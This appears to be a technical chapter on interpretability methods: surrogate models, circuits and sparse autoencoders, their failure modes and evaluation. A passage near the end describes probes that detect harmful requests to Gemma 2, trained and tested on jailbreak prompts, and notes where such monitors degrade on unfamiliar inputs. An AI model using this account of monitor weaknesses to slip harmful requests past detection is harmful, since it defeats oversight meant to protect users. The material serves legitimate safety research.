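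A larger tree can usually match the network more closely, but it is harder to read. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-dimensional example in which a tree with seven leaves matches a classifier on 92% of points. A tree can match some models exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 result that any random forest can be turned into a single tree with identical outputs. But even the smallest such tree may be too big for anyone to follow. An ordinary tree needs 461 splits to express the one-line rule "approve if at least 5 of these 10 conditions hold".

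*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) states the trade-off as a minimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, we choose the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$D(g; U) + \lambda\, C(g),$$

where $D$ is its mismatch with the network on a set of inputs $U$, $C$ is its complexity and $\lambda$ is the price of complexity. Suppose one tree has 7 leaves and disagrees with the network on 8% of inputs, while another has 30 leaves and disagrees on 4%. At a price of 0.002 per leaf, the small tree wins by 0.094 to 0.100. At 0.001, the large one wins by 0.070 to 0.087. Nothing in the data determines the right price, which depends on who has to read the tree.

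The third quantity is coverage, the range of inputs the surrogate is meant to describe. Narrowing it makes the other two easier to achieve together, which is why LIME can use such a short formula. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then fitted linear classifiers to circles of different sizes around one point. The classifiers generally matched the network better as the circles shrank, though an extremely small circle would give an accurate formula that applied to almost no other inputs. One input's coefficient was positive in the widest circle and negative in the narrower ones, so the direction of its effect depended on the coverage.

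Another way to limit coverage is to use a short list of rules for the easy cases and send the rest to a complex model. In the easy cases, the rules are the actual decision procedure, so it no longer matters how closely they match another model.

### What an average hides

Suppose a tree agrees with a bank's network on 95% of 1,000 applicants, and all 50 disagreements fall in a group of 100 people. The tree then matches the network for the other 900 applicants but for only half of this group, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible decisions.

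An auditor who used this tree to check for discrimination could reach the wrong conclusion in either direction. If the network approves 70% of applicants both inside and outside the group, but the tree refuses 50 group members whom the network approves, the tree approves only 20% of the group and makes the network look discriminatory. If the network instead approves only 20% of the group and the tree adds 50 approvals, the tree hides a real disparity. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that, in general, replacing a network with a surrogate changes the gap in approval rates between two groups by exactly the difference between the surrogate's average signed errors on them.

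They also checked whether fidelity differed between groups in real data on income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. For each dataset, they imitated a neural network and a logistic regression with a small tree and with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. In 13 of the 16 combinations, fidelity for the worst-served group was at most 1.5 percentage points below the average. The large gaps occurred with the neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. Fidelity for the worst-served racial group there was 11.5 points below average with the tree and 13.5 with the additive model. The worst-served group was not always the smallest. Giving every group the same number of training examples did not reliably close the gaps, and made one of them much larger.

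Reporting fidelity separately for each group would catch such failures, provided that someone thinks of the right groups. DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes another check called "internal fidelity", which compares SHAP or similar explanations of the surrogate and the original network to see whether the two rely on different inputs. Despite its name, this check need not examine the network's internal steps, since KernelSHAP uses only the model's outputs.

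### Explaining the model and explaining the world

A surrogate is trained to match a network, which may itself be wrong. For example, LIME correctly identified that a classifier relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies, even though snow is not a feature of either animal.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025, revised 2026) studies this difference using linear surrogates. A network's linearity score is the R-squared of the best linear fit to its outputs. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on $x \sin(x)$ plus noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. The network reached an R-squared of 0.98, but its linearity score was about zero. The curve is symmetric about $x = 0$, so upward slopes on one side cancel downward slopes on the other.

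The more interesting test used medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate matched the network with a score of 0.92. Eshbaugh then compared three models with the actual costs:

| Model | R-squared on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate lost all of the network's advantage over a simple linear model. Some loss is unavoidable, because the linear model trained on the costs is the best linear fit to them. The network's advantage was only 0.09, so most of it could lie in the 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate missed.

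More strangely, the surrogate did worse than the ordinary linear model, with an R-squared of 0.67 compared with 0.78. If both are exact least-squares fits and all the scores come from the same data, this can happen only when the network's errors follow a linear trend. To explain the gap, that trend would have to account for 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained, and correcting for it would raise the network's R-squared to 0.98. This seems unlikely, so part of the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate or divided the data.

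Eshbaugh's last experiment trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of areas by income. In that middle range, the surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 and a typical error of 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the network. In the poorest tenth, fidelity fell to 0.29 and the network was still more accurate. In the richest tenth, fidelity was almost the same as in the middle range, but the surrogate was more accurate than the network, with an error of 0.84 against 0.93. Fidelity therefore did not reflect the change in which model predicted prices better in rich areas.

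Researchers often mistake explanations of a model for evidence about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. They found that 42.5% made this mistake, for instance by using the results to infer which smartphone features customers prefer. In leading journals, the share was 16.1%.

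One study tested SHAP and LIME on 81 generated datasets with known rules, training an accurate model on each and comparing the explanations with the rules. On average, both methods recovered the direction of each input's effect and the inputs' relative importance well. But in the worst cases, LIME got the direction right only about half the time, and SHAP's ranking of the inputs had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the true ranking. Correlation between inputs was the main property of the data that made the explanations less reliable.

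These failures occurred even in highly accurate models. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of each other. In one dataset, the same input ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. Averaging the explanations of all ten models did not solve the problem, but disagreement between them was a useful warning sign. Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses that other methods can then test.

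### When the inputs change

Even a surrogate meant only to describe the network can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, later published at a 2024 conference, tested this by simplifying one part of a transformer and leaving the rest alone. They chose attention heads. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and a list called a key for each position it can attend to. It then gives the most weight to positions whose keys match the query best. Friedman and colleagues simplified this process in three ways:

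- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most, and the simplified model keeps only the first few.
- Clustering replaces each key or query with the nearest of a small number of typical ones.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the best match.

The first two depend on a sample of training data, while the third does not.

Their main task was predicting closing brackets. For example, the only correct closing bracket after `([]` is `)`. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The original models were almost perfect on new sequences, including those whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had not appeared in training. They were about 75% accurate on more deeply nested sequences.

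Using SVD to keep only four of the 32 dimensions in the second layer's keys and queries left nearly 100% of predictions on familiar patterns unchanged. On unfamiliar patterns, the simplified model made considerably more errors than the original. A version with eight dimensions also failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Anyone studying these SVD versions would have underestimated the transformer's abilities. A version with one-hot attention matched the original on unfamiliar patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so studying it would have led to an overestimate.

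Friedman and colleagues found a likely reason by examining the errors. The simplified keys and queries preserved whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but made exact depths harder to distinguish. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even is often enough to find the right bracket in easy sequences. SVD keeps the directions along which its sample varies most, so it can drop a direction that varies little there but is essential for harder inputs.

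They found the same problem in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified each head separately with SVD and tested only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, although more deeply nested Java caused no noticeable drop. The worst case was a head that helped copy words from earlier in the code. With 16 of that head's 64 dimensions left, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, and on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

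Simplified models sometimes work on new inputs. In another task, translating instructions into commands, Friedman and colleagues found no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations and only a small one for longer sequences. Their models were also tiny by current standards. But the researchers simplified only one part at a time, and simplifying a whole chain of parts might cause larger errors.

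Later work found similar problems with circuits, which are sets of a model's parts and connections that researchers believe carry out a behaviour. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note that changing a few of the examples used to find a circuit can change which parts it includes. They repeat the search on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the parts that it selects consistently. The resulting circuits were smaller and up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the circuit that best matched the model on the test at hand was sometimes the worse one. In one setting, choosing the best match in those cases lowered performance on held-out inputs by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

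In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that average scores can also hide a circuit's failures on inputs the model gets wrong. They studied GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". When everything outside the circuit was held at its average value, four kinds of circuit gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. In one test set, the model made 225 mistakes in 26,000 prompts. A circuit that reproduced none of those mistakes but matched the model on every other prompt would still agree with it 99.1% of the time.

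Adding attention heads at 63 selected positions to the best-known of these circuits raised its agreement on mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit was easier to read partly because it left out the parts that caused the errors. In other tasks, some of the gap arose because mistakes tend to be close calls, which a small change to the model can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with equally close correct answers, several of the gaps shrank, and for one model answering science questions, the circuit reproduced mistakes more often than correct answers.

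## Sparse autoencoders: splitting activations into features, and the test against random ones

LIME, SHAP and most global surrogates need only a network's inputs and outputs, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on the activations at one place inside the network. It learns features without a predefined list of concepts, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

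### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder converts an activation $x$, such as the residual stream at the word "bank", into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero. The decoder converts that list into $\hat x$, an approximation of $x$. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, use the standard form:

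$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $e_i$ holds the encoder weights of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and $c$ is a constant list of numbers. The bias $b_i$ works as a threshold. If it is negative, $x$ has to point some way along $e_i$ before the feature becomes active. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

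$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\| .$$

The squared length of $x - \hat x$ is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ is its weight. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, halving every feature activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

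This penalty grows with the strength of each active feature, so it also shrinks activations that the reconstruction needs. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero.

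Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 2% of the features in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest therefore had only about 12 million working features.

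### Three directions in a plane

Suppose the activations contain only two numbers, and a network uses them to store three concepts as directions of length 1, each 120 degrees from the others:

$$d_1 = (0, 1), \qquad d_2 = \left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, -\tfrac12\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, -\tfrac12\right).$$

We use these directions as both the encoder and decoder weights of the SAE, and set all biases to zero. The dot product of any two different directions is −1/2, so each concept that is present lowers the encoder's values for the other two.

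If only concept 1 is present, with strength 2, the activation is $(0, 2)$. The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, the ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder recovers $(0, 2)$ exactly.

Now suppose concepts 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1. The activation is $d_1 + d_2 = (\sqrt3/2,\, 1/2)$, which has length 1. The encoder computes $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$ for each of the two concepts and −1 for concept 3. Both concepts come back at half strength, so $\hat x$ is half of $x$ and the squared error is 0.25. If the data consists of the three possible pairs in equal numbers, the average activation is zero and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.25.

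The error comes from the encoder, because the decoder would reconstruct the input perfectly from strengths of 1 and 1. Doubling the encoder weights would produce those strengths, but a concept on its own would then come back at twice its true strength. Without biases, the encoder could get both cases right only if its weights for concept 1 gave 1 on $d_1$ and 0 on both $d_2$ and $d_3$. No weights can do that, because the three directions add up to zero.

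Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same three directions with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The squared error is again a quarter of the activation's squared length, but two of the three concepts are missing from the output. A reconstruction score alone would not distinguish the two cases.

### When an SAE finds the true features

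At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Cui and colleagues presented a theory built around such examples. They assume that each concept is absent with probability $S$, independently of the others, and that the activation is a fixed linear mixture of the concepts. Their SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty, and it uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. They prove that as $S$ approaches 1, the true directions become the best solution. If the SAE has exactly as many features as there are concepts, this solution is unique except for the order of the features.

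The two-dimensional case shows why. Extremely rare concepts almost always occur alone, and the SAE exactly recovers a concept that occurs alone. Real activations are far less sparse, since the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs had up to about 300 features active on an average token. But nearly perpendicular directions interfere much less than directions 120 degrees apart, so we can't tell from the theory how badly a real SAE will do.

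For less sparse concepts, Cui and colleagues derive a formula for the best SAE when overlapping directions form regular shapes such as the triangle above. It again uses the true directions, so the shrinking and vanishing would be unavoidable. But the formula holds less generally than they state. Four features pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, which the three true directions cannot do. With no sparsity penalty, an SAE with room for a fourth feature would do better with these four, only one of which is a true direction. Recovering common concepts therefore looks harder than the formula suggests.

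Their simulations agree with the general trend. They compressed 200 artificial concepts into 20 numbers and trained an SAE on the result. As the concepts became rarer, each SAE feature responded to fewer of them.

### Giving features names

The features of a trained SAE are numbered but not named. To interpret one, Templeton and colleagues looked at the 20 passages in their dataset that activated it most strongly. For feature 31164353 of the largest dictionary, these passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating passages matched the proposed name. Passages with strong activations matched well, while weaker activations often came from related subjects, such as other bridges and monuments. The researchers chose the features in this test because they were easy to interpret, so the result does not show how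 well a typical feature matches its name.

Nobody can read the top passages for millions of features, so language models now do most of the reading. One model reads a feature's top passages and writes a short description. Another model uses only that description to predict which passages in a new set activate the feature. A common version of this test uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score 0.5.

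This score can miss a serious fault. Because random passages rarely mention the Golden Gate Bridge, a feature that was active only on mentions of the bridge could get a perfect score even if it was inactive on half of them.

### Splitting and absorption

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, because a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l". This kind of splitting does little harm, because both features are easy to identify and a researcher can combine them, but it means that a dictionary has no single correct level of detail.

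Chanin and colleagues also describe a less obvious problem called feature absorption. The word "short" starts with S, so ideally an SAE would activate one feature for "short" and another for "starts with S". But it can use one feature instead of two by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature inactive on that word. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, this reduces the sparsity penalty from $2\lambda$ to $\sqrt2\lambda$, about $1.41\lambda$, and the reconstruction is just as good. The loss is therefore lower when the "starts with S" feature has exceptions.

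They confirmed this on artificial data with four concepts in perpendicular directions. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made concept 1 occur only with concept 0, without changing how often concept 1 occurred. The feature for concept 0 became inactive whenever concept 1 was present, and the feature for concept 1 pointed along the sum of the two concepts' directions.

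The same thing happens in real SAEs. Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In one SAE, feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, but it is inactive on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to that word, is active instead. Compared with feature 6510 when that feature is active, feature 1085 is only about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" direction but about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting feature 1085 to zero affected the model's choice of first letter far more than zeroing any other feature. That effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction before zeroing it.

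They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. A feature used as a detector is therefore likely to miss some cases for no apparent reason. The problem is even harder when two concepts always occur together in the data, because no method based on reconstruction alone can then reliably separate them (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

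### Different runs, different features

SAE training starts from random weights, and a different random start produces a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and paired up their features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction matched it to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. This standard is fairly loose because it allows the directions to differ by up to 46 degrees.

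Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP in the small open model Pythia-160M, and the two shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, Meta's larger open model, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%. They also trained nine SAEs on the smaller model, and about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Features that appeared in more runs tended to have better description scores, but some of the unshared ones were easy to interpret too, so any single run misses features that people could have understood. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones.

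Training on more data makes an SAE's features more repeatable, although the usual scores barely reflect this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on less data with reference SAEs trained on activations from 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was often close to the reference after a small fraction of that amount. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a close match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

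Gerasimov et al., as summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, found that unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur from run to run. Two perpendicular arrows describe a plane just as well after both are turned by 45 degrees within it, so two SAEs can recover the same plane with different arrows. This suggests that SAEs find real structure in the activations despite the instability. But researchers name individual features, and which features an SAE learns within a subspace may be partly an accident of training.

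### What the reconstruction leaves out

The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Some of an SAE's error comes from concepts that it detects but reconstructs too weakly, like the two in the plane that came back at half strength.

Other errors come from concepts that have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that appeared more often in the training data were generally more likely to have their own feature. The dictionary may still capture information about a borough without its own feature, because several broader features can together identify it.

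Part of the error may not consist of linear features, in which case a larger dictionary of the same kind would not remove it. Chanin and colleagues cite a study by Engels et al., which found that not all SAE error can be broken down linearly.

### Trained features against random ones

An SAE could reconstruct activations well and have readable features without finding the concepts the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They ran tests on artificial data, where they knew the true features, and on language models, where they compared trained SAEs with partly random ones.

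The artificial activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 true features with random directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. The fourth type, Matryoshka, trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

| SAE type | True features recovered, equal frequencies | True features recovered, very unequal frequencies |
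|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, the three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 true directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. When feature frequencies varied, which is more realistic, all four types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost only the most common features.

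For the real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs along with three kinds of baseline:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights are random and fixed, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

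They had noticed that decoder directions moved very little early in training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its decoder directions were still close to where they had started.

Besides reconstruction and description scores, they used two tests of individual features. In probing, they picked the one feature that best separated texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately it classified new texts. In editing, they replaced some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

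These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features per token:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

On the description test, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests is not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

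Parts of this argument have good replies. Their headline figures use whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The frozen decoder comes close to the fully trained SAEs on probing but is far behind on reconstruction and editing. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing.

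The most successful baseline, soft-frozen, is also the least random, because each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point. That is enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting point, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these features have practically no chance of matching a given true direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more, but substantial partial matches are still possible.

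The soft-frozen SAE's encoder is also completely free to learn. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the description test measures this activity. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The soft-frozen SAE's high description score is therefore weak evidence that random features are as readable as learned ones.

The artificial data may be unusually difficult too. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while the Gemma SAEs in the table have 160 in 2,304, so the artificial data has almost three times as many active features per dimension. TopK's near-perfect result when features were equally frequent shows that the task is solvable. But this success did not extend to Gemma, where TopK's partly random versions again came close to the trained one.

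On Llama 3 8B, the fully trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.53 on the editing test, while a baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.49. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every other fact. These scores are too close together to tell us much about either the SAE or the baseline. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against the method, and the editing results support that narrower claim. Training clearly improves an SAE, especially its reconstructions, but a description score of 0.9 means little without the score of a partly random SAE for comparison.

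### Certifying a reconstruction

A researcher may only need to know whether the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, show how to check this with a statistical guarantee. They build a proxy for the original model by replacing the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and running the remaining layers as usual. They measure both models' losses in bits, as the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the actual next token. To keep the loss finite, they first mix each model's probabilities equally with a uniform distribution.

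Their certificate is an upper limit on the original model's loss on new text:

$$L_{\text{model}} \;\le\; L_{\text{proxy}} + \text{gap} + \Delta\,\eta + \text{sampling margin}.$$

The gap is the average difference in loss between the model and the proxy. The proxy may use only features that appeared in a separate calibration sample, and $\eta$ is the share of new sequences that need a feature outside that sample. $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B. The sampling margin shrinks with more test sequences.

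At layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the three measured terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, or about 7.2 in total. With 10,000 test sequences, the margin raises the limit to 7.9. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from giving every token the same probability, which is 16.97 bits for this model. Earlier layers did much worse:

| Layer | Proxy loss (bits) | Gap (bits) | Limit with unlimited test data (bits) | Same likeliest token as the model |
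|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could never receive a non-vacuous certificate, however much test data there was. To find out why, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal traced the reconstruction error through the later layers. Errors made at early layers grew sharply within one or two layers, while errors made at late layers started smaller and hardly grew. The layers of GPT-2 small differed much less, so the pattern depends on the model and its SAEs. The figures may also understate how well some SAEs perform, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only a fixed number of the largest feature activations, whatever rule the SAE was trained with.

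Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because uniform guessing predicts text extremely poorly and is easy to beat. Layer 20 passes even though the proxy's most likely token matches the model's only 36% of the time. The formula also measures fidelity indirectly, since it counts the damage from the SAE twice, in the proxy's loss and again in the gap. For most purposes, the gap and the agreement rate are easier to interpret than the certificate built from them. None of these numbers measures whether individual features correspond to concepts, a question Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly leave aside.

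Even an SAE with perfect reconstructions and stable, readable features would describe the activations at only one point in the network. At the word "bank", it might show that a riverside feature is active, and researchers could use that feature to detect or steer the model's behaviour. But it would not show which earlier words activated the feature, or through which weights. If two networks produced identical activations at that layer by different steps, one SAE would fit both equally well. To describe how a network computes its activations, researchers need a model of the steps between them, such as a transcoder.

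## Sparse autoencoder features put to use: detecting, steering and auditing

If SAE features correspond to concepts that a model uses, they should help people with practical tasks such as detecting a dangerous request, changing what the model writes or finding out why it misbehaved. Simpler methods can be used for the same tasks, so researchers can check whether an SAE does better.

### Detecting harmful requests

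The standard way to detect a known concept in a model's activations is a linear probe. Researchers collect prompts with and without the concept, record the model's activation $x$ on each one, and fit a weight to every number in $x$. The probe then gives a new prompt the score

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. An SAE probe uses the same formula but replaces $x$ with the activations of a few SAE features. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random prompt with the concept above a random prompt without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

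An ordinary probe has thousands of weights, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this and so work better on unfamiliar inputs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this prediction and published the results in March 2025.

They tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model. The training data combined harmful requests from one dataset, HarmBench, with harmless ones from another, Alpaca. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also put alarming text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it. The unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were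 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

| Probe | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Much worse, even on the training prompts | Worse, though sometimes close |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | AUC about 0.002 lower | AUC about 0.05 lower |

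The SAE probes did worst where Smith and colleagues had expected them to have an advantage. The researchers suspected that the SAE had been trained on too few conversations, but training it further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The last row of the table shows part of the reason. A linear probe on the reconstruction can use everything the SAE preserves, so its lower score means the SAE loses some relevant information. The loss hardly matters on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it lowers the AUC to about 0.95, which means the probe ranks 1 pair in 20 wrongly instead of 1 in 1,000.

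Smith and colleagues suggest other possible reasons. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect SAE. An SAE may have features for misleading patterns as well as for the real signal, in which case using only a few features would not prevent choosing the wrong ones. They were left unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe benefited from data that an SAE had helped to clean. In an early version, one of the features that best separated the harmful and harmless datasets seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned to treat questions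 as harmless.

### The same comparison on 113 tasks

One task could be an exception, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on 113 tasks. These included recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and the names of basketball players. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. Choosing on validation data avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score, which makes SAEs look better than they are.

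With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by reducing the training set to as few as two examples, making one class much rarer than the other, or mislabeling up to half of the training examples. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

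Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on altered inputs in eight tasks, and SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the examples it was based on but did not indicate that the feature would miss the phrase in French.

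Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology dataset. They used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the highest activation, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from all the tokens, the share fell by more than half, to 8.7%. These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, so they depend on a handful of cases.

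SAE features were more useful for finding faults in the datasets. In one dataset of human and AI-written text, a feature that responded mainly to full stops distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. In another dataset, a feature for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the official labels, and many of the sentences it flagged were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

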